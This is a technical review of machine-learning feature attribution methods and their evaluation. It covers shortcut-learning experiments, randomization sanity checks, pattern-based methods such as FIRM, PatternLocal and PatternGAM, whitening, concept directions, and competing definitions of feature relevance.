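A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They first gave every photograph the same distribution of lightness, averaging 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the confounded setting, they then darkened half of the animal photographs to an average of 0.33 and brightened half of the vehicle photographs to 0.67. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third setting,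 they did not darken or brighten any photographs.

Networks trained in the confounded setting again learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.97 on confounded test data but 0.64 on balanced data. The other networks had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90 on all test data.

The researchers measured the importance assigned to the lightness channel relative to the average of all three channels. Four of the five methods gave lightness more relative importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones in every training setting. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the scores reflect information about the class. In the confounded setting, a dark image indicates an animal as strongly as a bright one indicates a vehicle, so under that view both changes should have raised the importance of lightness.

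DeConvNet behaved this way. Its scores for lightness rose for both dark and bright pictures in the confounded setting and showed no noticeable difference in the other two settings. The training setting also had some effect on the remaining methods. The gap between dark and bright pictures was wider for confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

### Absolute values and randomized networks

There appears to be no published reply to *Feature salience* yet, but an older debate raised objections that apply to it. Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, a kind of test that Sixt and colleagues later ran on PatternAttribution. In a large image classifier, the plain gradient changed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, but their maps resembled the originals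 only in the absolute values of the scores. With the signs included, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined integrated gradients on pictures of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get zero attribution in any network, which makes the maps from two networks look alike. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out but still compared absolute values, the correlation between attributions from a trained network and a randomized one settled at about 0.4. Multiplying the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the picture alone.

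Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide cancellation between positive and negative scores. In the earlier example of x₁ − x₂, a disturbance of 3 changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 4 and −3. The output stays the same, but the sum of the absolute scores rises from 1 to 7. A watermark can therefore have a high ratio even when the network cancels its effect completely.

This also makes suppression harder to rule out than Clark and colleagues suggest. They expected suppression to produce higher ratios in the balanced networks than in the watermark-free ones, and found the opposite. But their prediction covers only suppression that a network learns from the watermark itself. A network trained on ordinary photographs may learn to cancel differences in lighting, and could treat a pale watermark the same way.

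In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped develop LRP, defend maps that change little when a network's upper layers are randomized. They argue that the early layers of a trained network respond little to uniform areas such as a lake or grass. Later layers cannot recover what the early ones discard, so a correct map should give such areas low scores whatever the later layers do. Binder and colleagues also prove that maps of pure noise do very well in the randomization test, which makes it a poor way to rank methods.

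Clark and colleagues trained entire networks, so their experiment avoids the problems of randomizing a few layers. But all their networks were trained on the same cat and dog images and may have developed similar edge detectors in their early layers. A correct map could then show the watermark's edges in every setting. The methods whose scores changed direction with the colour values are harder to defend.

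### Baselines, settings and other methods

Clark and colleagues ran the methods with the default settings of standard software, including a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey call that baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred copy or an average image. Either would change the results, but the methods would probably still credit the watermark. With an average image as the baseline, a pixel's score depends on how far its value is from the average at that position, and a pale watermark usually differs a lot from that average. Subtracting a blurred copy from a picture removes its overall brightness and leaves mainly the edges, so this baseline would replace a bias toward bright pixels with a bias toward edges.

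Better settings might also help. Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method to highlight the right objects requires someone to mark those objects first, which is usually impossible and would defeat the purpose of discovering unexpected features. They acknowledge that they tested only one type of network. Their ratio also compares the watermark with the whole picture, so the animals may have scored as high as the watermark or higher.

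The conclusion also may not extend to methods they did not test. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested several on about 45,000 brain scans in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, which Haufe also co-authored. Using unaltered scans, they constructed prediction targets that each depended on one known region, such as the volume of a particular structure, and checked that predictions failed without that region. LRP highlighted large areas outside the relevant region. It did better on big, high-contrast shapes such as the ventricles, which led the researchers to suggest that it responds to contrast.

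SmoothGrad, which does not require multiplying the gradient by the input, was consistently accurate on the scans and did better than LRP. On ordinary photographs, LRP did better. The object to recognize in a photograph often stands out from its background, so a method that favours visible structure will often highlight the object simply because it is conspicuous.

### The horse photographs

Attribution's best-known success in finding a shortcut also involved a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom, which nobody had noticed. The researchers applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes small patches of a picture and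 feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The map for a horse picture was brightest at the tag.

*Feature salience* shows that a bright tag in a map is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a watermark can also appear bright in the map of a network trained without watermarks. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the map to locate the tag, then got stronger evidence by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. These tests show that the tag influenced the decision, and its presence on so many horse pictures explains why.

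The case also provides evidence against the idea that appearance alone determines the scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a deep network. For the same picture, its map highlighted the horse and rider but not the tag, and removing the tag changed neither the map nor the prediction. The comparison is imperfect because they used different LRP rules for the two models. For the deep network, they used LRP-αβ with the same settings that Clark and colleagues later chose, so this method does not always highlight watermarks. The deep network was pretrained on ImageNet, which is much larger than the set of 6,720 pictures on which Clark and colleagues trained theirs.

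*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a similar test with VGG-16 trained on the same collection. The test used a version of LRP that produces a range of maps to reflect uncertainty about the network, and the tag had high relevance even near the bottom of that range. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network relied on the tag. The result shows that the highlight is stable, but one that came from brightness or edges would be stable too.

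Two other findings by Lapuschkin and colleagues are difficult to explain by appearance. They grouped the deep network's maps for aeroplanes and found that the network partly relied on the padding that made the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue, with little structure for an edge detector to pick up. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. They also computed maps for networks at 200 stages of learning the video game Breakout, using the same recorded frames each time. Relevance shifted first to the ball, then to the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 rounds of training to the tunnels that skilled players dig through the wall of bricks. Since the frames were the same, the shift must have come from changes in the networks.

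## Methods designed to give uninformative features no credit

In the example x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, the weights (1, −1) cancel the disturbance d because both features contain it. If the features were independent, a model with the same weights would combine two separate pieces of information about the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model properly requires knowing the correlations or the causal structure of its data. Several methods therefore use the distribution of the data as well as the model. cc-Shapley needs a full causal graph, but most of the others need only a representative sample.

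### FIRM

Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, started from a method for classifying DNA. That method measures how much a short string of letters at a given position changes a classifier's average output. Their generalization, FIRM, works for any feature and takes two steps:

q(t) = average output over the cases with xⱼ = t

FIRM of xⱼ = standard deviation of q(xⱼ) over the data

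If knowing a feature does not change the expected output, q is flat and the feature scores zero. In the Gaussian example, the suppressor x₂ scores zero because the noise left in the output is unrelated to x₂. The score of x₁ is about 0.97.

It is hard to estimate q from real data, because few cases share the same value of a continuous feature. If the features are Gaussian, Zien and colleagues suggest an approximation that needs only the covariances and the model's gradient at the average input:

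FIRM of xⱼ ≈ |Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) × ∂f/∂xₖ| / SD(xⱼ)

For a linear model, the sum is the covariance between the feature and the output, so FIRM is zero for the same features as the linear pattern. The approximation gives 0.96 for x₁, close to the exact value, but is less reliable for a strongly curved model, whose gradient at the average input may not be typical. When data are scarce, Zien and colleagues also suggest fitting a straight line to the output and using its slope.

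FIRM can credit a feature that the model never received if that feature is correlated with the output. Zien and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does help with finding where the target shows up in the data. But it also makes FIRM unsuitable for checking which inputs a model uses, as Mauri and colleagues found for patterns. FIRM also gives one score per feature for the whole model, so it can't explain individual predictions.

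### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen designed PatternLocal to explain single predictions of non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* describes how the method first approximates the model near one case with a linear function, then converts that function's weights into a pattern.

For an image, the procedure is:

1. Choose a simplified description of the image, such as the values of a few hundred patches. The method can also use the original pixels.
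2. Fit a linear function with weights w to the model's output near the image, using LIME, KernelSHAP (a way to estimate Shapley values by regression) or the gradient.
3. Describe real training images in the same way, and give each a weight K that falls with its distance from the image.
4. Apply the linear function to each training image to get ỹ = w·x.
5. Measure how strongly each feature varies with ỹ across the weighted training images.

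The last step gives the score

aⱼ = Cov_K(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var_K(ỹ) + λ)

where the subscript K means that nearby images count more, and λ is the strength of a penalty on the squared scores. LIME's artificial cases lack the correlations between features, and the third step brings them back by using real data.

The formula uses the linear function's output, not the true label. If it used the label, the scores would describe the task and no longer depend on the model.

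Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features and two independent signals, s₁ and s₂:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The target is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so the best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Take a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1. The gradient there is proportional to (1, 2, 1), which makes the suppressor x₃ look as important as x₁. But the local function is

ỹ = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂

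The disturbance cancels out, so ỹ is uncorrelated with x₃ across the whole dataset, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

### Neighbourhood size and regularization

The proof that x₃ gets exactly zero uses unweighted covariances over all the data, although the formula requires weighted ones. The difference matters when the neighbourhood is small. For the model x₁ − x₂, suppose y and d are Gaussian with variance 1, and the weight K falls with distance as a Gaussian curve of width σ. The ratio of x₂'s score to x₁'s is then −1/(1 + σ²).

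| Width σ of the neighbourhood | Score of the suppressor relative to x₁ |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.92 |

The two features hardly vary together inside a small round neighbourhood, so one can no longer tell from the data that x₂ shares noise with x₁. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero, PatternLocal's output approaches the weights it started with. The method therefore works best with a small neighbourhood for the linear approximation and a large one for the covariances, and its software sets the two sizes separately.

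A large neighbourhood causes a different problem if the disturbance multiplies the signal. In the example of the fabric and the white wall, if we don't take logarithms, the best model divides the fabric's brightness by the wall's. Suppose reflectance averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and illumination averages 1 with a variance of 0.1. For a fabric with a reflectance of 0.8 under average light, the covariances over all the data are 0.029 for the fabric and −0.030 for the wall, so the uninformative wall gets slightly more credit than the fabric. Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four *XAI-TRIS* tasks but left out the multiplicative one.

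The penalty λ is meant to stabilize the scores when there are few similar training images. However, λ appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks every score by the same factor. Rescaling the maps to a standard range before evaluation removes this effect. An L1 penalty does change the map, because it sets small scores to zero.

### PatternLocal on the benchmarks

On *XAI-TRIS* images of 64 × 64 pixels, PatternLocal did clearly better than LIME and all the gradient methods in the XOR and rigid tasks. But in the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds, simple edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better.

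The most informative test, on the XOR task, gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise while keeping the signal's share of the image fixed. As the proportion of smoothed noise grew, every other method got worse, but PatternLocal's results stayed about the same. Since the shapes did not get fainter, this is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces credit for suppressors and not just errors in general.

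The comparison still favoured PatternLocal in one respect, because it had more settings to tune. It had four, LIME had one, and the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method by running 200 trials and keeping the settings whose maps best matched the correct pixels on validation images. In practice nobody knows the correct pixels, so users would have to choose the neighbourhood size some other way.

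The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the earth mover's distance between each map and the lesions, and the share of the total score that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
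|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the edge filter and every gradient method. With only the highest scores included, it had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP put more of their score inside the lesions. The results of those two methods varied greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the comparison of only the highest scores more realistic, because people tend to look only at the most important regions. That is reasonable, but the table doesn't support their conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms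 existing methods" on both benchmarks.

Part of the difference comes from resolution. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches, which rarely fit a lesion exactly, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. The comparison with LIME is fairer because both used patches. On average, PatternLocal scored 2.5 patches per scan above 0.9, compared with 4.5 for LIME, and those patches were closer to the lesions.

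The published version adds a test on EEG recordings of people imagining movements. The explanations looked physiologically plausible, but that is weaker evidence than matching a known correct explanation.

PatternLocal needs training data that resemble the case being explained, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. It also needs each feature to have roughly the same meaning in every case, which is true of brain scans in a standard position but not of ordinary photographs. cc-Shapley has the same problem with photographs.

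### PatternGAM

An additive model, often called a GAM, adds up one curve per feature:

output = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The output can be a transformed prediction, such as the log odds of dying. Many researchers find these models easy to interpret because anyone can plot the curves. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls such plots an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.

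A curve can still slope for a feature that is independent of the target. The model x₁ − x₂ is additive, and its curve for the suppressor is the line −x₂. In the blood-pressure example, the curve for age slopes downward, and a doctor could conclude that age protects against the disease.

Clark and colleagues developed PatternGAM to correct such readings. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, they extend the linear pattern by replacing each feature with its curve:

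aⱼ = Cov(fⱼ(xⱼ), output) / Var(output)

The model x₁ − x₂ outputs y, which is unrelated to −x₂, so the suppressor x₂ scores zero. If a model consists only of single-feature curves, these scores always add up to 1 because the curves add up to the output.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own, since a curve's scale is arbitrary. Clark and colleagues therefore also fit a logistic regression to each curve separately:

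new curve = bⱼ × fⱼ(xⱼ) + constant

This adjustment keeps the shape of the curve that the full model learned for a feature, but changes its height and direction to match the feature's relationship with the target when considered alone. A suppressor has no such relationship, so its adjusted curve is flat.

bⱼ can be negative. In the example from Nickerson and Brown, a feature has a correlation of 0.10 with the outcome but a weight of −0.26 in the full model. Its score aⱼ is −0.11. If we refit its curve with ordinary regression, the slope changes from −0.26 to +0.10, the slope of a regression on that feature alone.

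Clark and colleagues applied the method to hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients, with death as the target. One feature had a sloping curve but was uninformative by itself. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third was informative by itself but had little role in the full model. The researchers also analyzed COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. Neither dataset comes with a list of truly informative features, so these analyses show how the interpretation changes but cannot confirm that it is correct. On *XAI-TRIS*, where the informative features are known, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of the curves, on a measure that did not penalize missed pixels.

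PatternGAM can correct a curve's height and direction but not its shape. In Nickerson and Brown's example, the full model gives the feature a weight of zero when the correlation is 0.264. The feature's curve is therefore flat, and no value of bⱼ can make it slope, even though the feature is more informative than before. A similar failure could occur if high and low values of a feature both indicated disease but the model used that feature only for a straight-line correction.

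Another difficulty is that different curves can produce the same predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several forms of this problem and argues for caution in calling the models interpretable. Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, x. A model can compute x as 3x − 2x, with one curve for each thermometer. The scores aⱼ are then 3 and −2, although the thermometers are equally informative. Refitting solves this case because both curves end up with the same slope. Refitting would not help if the model had put all the weight on one thermometer and given the other a flat curve.

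### Whitening the inputs before training

PatternLocal and PatternGAM reinterpret a trained model. Whitening instead changes the data used to train a new one. It removes the correlations that let a model cancel noise, so the new model gains less from using suppressors. A linear model's weights then match its pattern.

Clark and colleagues compared five transformations in their 2026 study of whitening. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation all remove correlations while keeping each new feature close to an original one, but they calculate the transformation from different matrices.

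Cholesky whitening works through the features in order. It only rescales the first, then removes from each later feature whatever the earlier ones can predict. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that all the others cannot predict. It is not strictly whitening, because the resulting features can still be correlated.

The researchers used *XAI-TRIS* images of 8 × 8 pixels with smoothed backgrounds. They trained new models on each transformed version of the images and applied 16 attribution methods. On average, sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation raised scores nearly to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but did worse than these three. Results varied widely between attribution methods and between models, and whitening did not help in every case. Maps from integrated gradients and Gradient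 SHAP became visibly more concentrated on the shapes.

The ranking was different in the two-feature Gaussian example, where only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. It replaces the first feature with x₁ − 1.01x₂, which is already the best model's output, so adding the suppressor would not improve the model.

Clark and colleagues expect this result to fail with more features. For a least-squares model, though, it should hold for any number of features, as long as none is an exact combination of the others. Call the part of xⱼ that the other features cannot predict rⱼ. The best weights are then

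weight on rⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, y) / Var(rⱼ)

This follows because each rⱼ is proportional to one entry of Σₓ⁻¹x, and the least-squares output is the sum of those entries, each multiplied by its Cov(xⱼ, y). A feature that is uncorrelated with the target therefore gets no credit. The poor results on images probably have other causes. Neighbouring pixels in a smoothed image almost determine each other, so the unpredictable parts are tiny and hard to estimate. Most of the tasks were also non-linear.

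The result for Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the features. Clark and colleagues put x₁ first, so the method subtracts part of x₁ from x₂. This adds some of the target to the new second feature, which then gets a non-zero weight. If x₂ came first, the method would subtract 1.01x₂ from x₁, and the suppressor would get no weight. But choosing that order requires knowing which feature is the suppressor. For the images, the researchers tried only one order, from the top left pixel to the bottom right.

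Such mixing is the main obstacle to interpreting whitened data, because a high score for a new feature may come from any of the original features it contains. Mixing may do little harm in images with smoothed noise, where sphering mostly subtracts neighbouring pixels from each other and each new pixel still belongs to roughly the same place, but a mixture of age, weight and blood pressure in a table of medical data has no such position. Clark and colleagues add that when the data contain more independent sources than features, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative sources, which could make explanations worse.

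Whitening needs enough data to estimate the covariances accurately. It also requires training a new model, so it can't explain one already in use. Because it removes only linear relationships, a suppressor with a nonlinear relationship to the noise can still get credit.

### Concept directions in hidden layers

The difference between filters and patterns also matters inside a network. A hidden layer represents each picture as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often look for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a human concept, such as "band-aid". They collect pictures with and without band-aids, train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and use its weights as the direction, which is called a concept activation vector.

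Such a classifier is a filter, so its weights depend on what it has to cancel as well as on the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed using the pattern instead:

direction of the concept = Cov(activations, t) / Var(t)

Here t is +1 for pictures with the concept and −1 for those without it. The result is proportional to the difference between the two sets' average activations, so computing it doesn't require training a classifier or choosing a penalty.

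Concept directions are often used in TCAV, which tests whether a network's output would rise if the activations moved in the concept's direction. The test takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the direction. Suppose the output is a₁ − a₂ and the concept adds equally to both activations, so its pattern is (1, 1). The output does not depend on the concept, and the pattern correctly gives 1 − 1 = 0. But if strong noise affects only a₁, the best classifier for the concept relies almost entirely on a₂, and its filter is close to (0, 1). The test then gives about −1, as if the concept lowered the output. Pahde and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation, where the filter's result changed as they rotated the noise.

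To test real networks, they needed to know the true direction, so they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and used computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts. The difference between a picture's activations with and without the concept gave the true direction for that picture. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine. As expected, the support vector machine was better at detecting the concept.

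The birds also provided a test of TCAV. Each class had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. TCAV detected this dependence perfectly in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image-classification network, when it used patterns as directions. The classifiers' weights gave weaker results. In a third network, ResNet-18, all the directions worked equally well.

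Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to remove shortcuts. They had put timestamps only on melanoma pictures and brightened X-rays of only one age group, so the networks learned to rely on the timestamps and the brightness. Further training with a penalty on sensitivity to the concept's direction should make the networks stop relying on them. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures and on biased ones, where every picture has the timestamp or the extra brightness.

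| Network and added clue | Clean, before | Clean, pattern | Biased, before | Biased, support vector machine | Biased, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

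The pattern usually removed more of the shortcut than the support vector machine did, though it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean pictures. In VGG-16, the share of LRP relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern and to 55% with the support vector machine. LRP can highlight a timestamp because it is conspicuous, but the test pictures were the same before and after, so the fall must come from changes in the network.

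This method needs pictures labelled for the concept, and the pattern it finds also includes anything that tends to accompany the concept. If the pictures with band-aids mostly show pale skin, the difference between the averages will point partly toward pale skin. A filter may cancel that part, so the pattern is not always the better direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

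### Features that are informative only together

Methods that measure each feature's own association with the output can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model multiplies the results of two fair coin flips, each coded as +1 or −1. The average output is zero whether a given coin lands heads or tails, so FIRM scores both coins zero.

Zien and colleagues let any function of the inputs count as a feature, and the product of the two coins gets a FIRM score of 1. But knowing which product to test is difficult. A 64 × 64 image has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels, and an interaction may involve more than two pixels.

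The same choice arises with PatternGAM. A sum of separate curves cannot represent a product, so the model needs an extra function for the pair. Clark and colleagues extend their method to such functions, but the credit then goes to the pair rather than to either feature. Whitening has no effect on the coins because they are already uncorrelated. Concept patterns fail if a concept is encoded only in whether two activations have the same sign, because the average activations can then be the same with and without the concept.

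PatternLocal credits both coins. When both show +1, the gradient of the product is (1, 1), and each coin varies with the sum of the two. In the earlier example with x₁, x₂ and x₃, each feature is independent of the target on its own, yet PatternLocal credits x₁ and x₂ and gives the suppressor, x₃, no credit. It therefore violates the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it, although most people would probably consider its answer right.

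Wilming and colleagues had anticipated this conflict in their work on linear models. They noted that objects of different classes can appear in the same places in an image, so the information about class lies in the dependencies between pixels. In such cases, they wrote, it may not always be possible to separate features related to the target from unrelated ones.

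## When crediting an independent feature is correct

PatternLocal seems right to credit the two coins, even though each coin, like a suppressor, is independent of the target. So we can't conclude from independence alone that crediting a feature is a mistake, and researchers disagree about when it is.

One side holds that an attribution describes a model, so any feature the model computes with should get credit, whatever its relation to the target. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes marginal Shapley values as crediting only features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues cite a formal version of this view, the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature whose value never affects the output. A suppressor's value does affect the output, so the axiom allows it credit.

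The other side holds that people read the scores as evidence about the target. Wilming and colleagues say people typically make this assumption, but they qualify the claim with "as we believe" and did not test it. The review of business studies that used SHAP or LIME supports them, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the problem could be the readers' mistake rather than a flaw in the scores.

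### Two meanings of "using" a feature

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, give an example that makes the first position harder to hold:

x₁ = y − x₂

Here y and x₂ are independent, and the best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y. This is the original two-feature example with the sign of x₂ reversed.

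Suppose a bank wants to estimate y, the amount a customer normally has left over each month. The bank sees x₁, the amount left over this month, and x₂, this month's one-off costs, such as a car repair. If one-off costs don't depend on a customer's normal surplus, x₂ alone carries no information about y. The model estimates y by adding x₂ back to x₁. The table shows a customer with a normal surplus of 500 and a repair of 300, and two ways to raise x₂ to 400.

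| Situation | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| The repair costs 400 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| The repair costs 300, but a clerk types 400 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The model uses x₂ in the sense that its output changes when someone edits the entry for x₂ and leaves the other entries alone. But when x₂ changes in the world, everything it influences changes too, and the output stays the same, so in that sense the model does not use x₂. Customers with high one-off costs also get the same outputs, on average, as customers with low ones.

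No attribution method can satisfy both the sensitivity axiom and the statistical association property on this problem. The sensitivity axiom, proposed with integrated gradients, says that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Suppose a customer has x₁ = 200 and x₂ = 300, and the baseline is a customer with x₁ = 200 and no one-off costs. The outputs are 500 and 200, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂. The statistical association property requires a score of zero because x₂ is independent of the target. Haufe and colleagues call such axioms "meaningful sanity checks" but object that they do not define a correct explanation.

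Wilming and colleagues also object to the model-side view because correlated features cannot change separately, so editing one at a time gives limited insight into how the model behaves in normal use. They accept that knowing which inputs influence the output may help with debugging. This objection applies less to the comparison of the two customers, because both are realistic. However, the customers differ in y as well as in x₂, so the comparison shows that x₂ is informative about y once x₁ is known, but not that a repair changes anyone's result.

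The objection also depends on how the inputs are causally related. A repair lowers the month's surplus, so x₂ can't change in the world without x₁. In the EEG example, the second channel is only a separate recording of the heartbeat. A faster heartbeat changes both channels, but a loose electrode changes only the second channel and, with it, the model's output. A technician needs to know that the model depends on that electrode, and a score of zero would hide this dependence.

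### Two coins, or a message and its key

The second position also has a difficult case, the two fair coins, where y is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match (exclusive-or). A standard that judges features one at a time gives neither coin credit, although a model that sees both always predicts y correctly.

*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) applied several measures to this problem. Four measures of pairwise dependence, including ordinary correlation, gave both inputs zero. The importance score built into XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, gave one input all the credit. A tree that first splits the cases by one coin gains nothing, because y stays at 50% in both groups. Splitting each group by the other coin then makes the prediction perfect, so the second coin gets all the credit, even though the order of the coins is arbitrary.

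The data cannot justify crediting the coins because they determine y while denying credit to a suppressor because it only removes noise. Let y be a one-bit secret message and x₂ a random one-bit key. To encrypt the message, the sender sets x₁ to 1 if y and x₂ differ and to 0 if they match. Neither the encrypted bit nor the key alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal it completely. All the probabilities are the same as for the coins, yet the key is a suppressor, since it is independent of the message and serves only to undo the disturbance in x₁.

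A method that uses only the data and the model therefore cannot distinguish the coins from the key, but one that also uses the causal structure can. When x₁ and x₂ differ, Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley gives each coin a score of ¼. In the encryption example, it gives ¼ to the encrypted bit and zero to the key.

The researchers who proposed the association standard have changed their answer to this objection. In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues wrote that features with only a conditional link to the target "can be of little interest in practice". They also described artificial cases where a feature influences the target but opposing effects cancel the association, and called these "rather irrelevant in practice". By 2023, Wilming and colleagues had listed the one-feature definition among the limitations of their work and asked for clear definitions that cover interactions. Clark and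 colleagues counted features linked to the target by construction, which is possible only when researchers have built the data. Martin and Haufe now state that "univariate importance is insufficient".

### Strong and weak relevance

Researchers working on feature selection had met the same problem decades earlier. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) compared four existing definitions of a relevant feature. One of them, which amounts to statistical association, calls a feature relevant if knowing its value can change the probability of a class. The paper points out that this definition fails on exclusive-or.

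Their test case adds redundant features to the two coins, making five binary features in total. The fourth is always the opposite of the second, the fifth is always the opposite of the third, and y is 1 when the first and second differ. None of the five is relevant by the association definition, but all five are relevant by another definition, including the third and fifth, which have nothing to do with y.

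Kohavi and John therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does no harm but adding it to some smaller set of features would help. In the test case, the first feature is strongly relevant. The second and fourth are weakly relevant, because either can replace the other. The other two are irrelevant.

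A suppressor such as x₂ in the Gaussian example is strongly relevant by this definition, because the best classifier is less accurate without it. An informative feature with an exact copy in the data is only weakly relevant, because removing it while keeping the copy doesn't reduce accuracy. The association standard ranks the copied feature above the suppressor. The two standards are compatible, because Kohavi and John wanted to know which features a classifier needs, while Haufe's group wants to know which features are associated with the target.

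### Splitting the credit into parts

If a single score can't answer both questions, one solution is to report several. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, divide a feature's importance into three parts. They start with the share of the target's variance that the best possible model explains. The total importance of a feature is the drop in that share when the feature is removed and the model refitted. The three parts are:

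1. The feature's own contribution, which is the share it explains by itself.
2. The contribution of interactions. To find it, fit the best model of the form g₁(feature) + g₂(all other features). Whatever the full model predicts beyond this sum is interaction, and its variance is the contribution.
3. The contribution of dependence, which is the remainder. It can be positive or negative.

For two features, the third part is

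−[Var(E[g₁ | x₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | x₁]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂)]

The two variances measure how well each feature can substitute for the other, and they always reduce the importance. The covariance can raise the importance when it is negative, which happens when values that tend to occur together push the prediction in opposite directions.

In the example x₁ = y − x₂, suppose y and x₂ are Gaussian with variance 1. The model is the sum of g₁ = x₁ and g₂ = x₂, so there is no interaction. The covariance of the two terms is −1, and the third part is −(1 + ½ − 2) = ½. All the credit for x₂ comes from dependence. For the coins, the best sum of separate functions is a constant, so all the credit comes from interaction.

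König and colleagues also describe students who earn 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students did the homework and half attended the session, but only a quarter of those who attended had done the homework, compared with three-quarters of those who didn't attend. Both groups average 3 points, so attendance doesn't help guess a student's points unless the homework is also known.

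The table gives the results for all these features as shares of the target's variance.

| Feature | Total | Own contribution | Interaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = y − x₂ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x₂, the suppressor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each coin | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Review session | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

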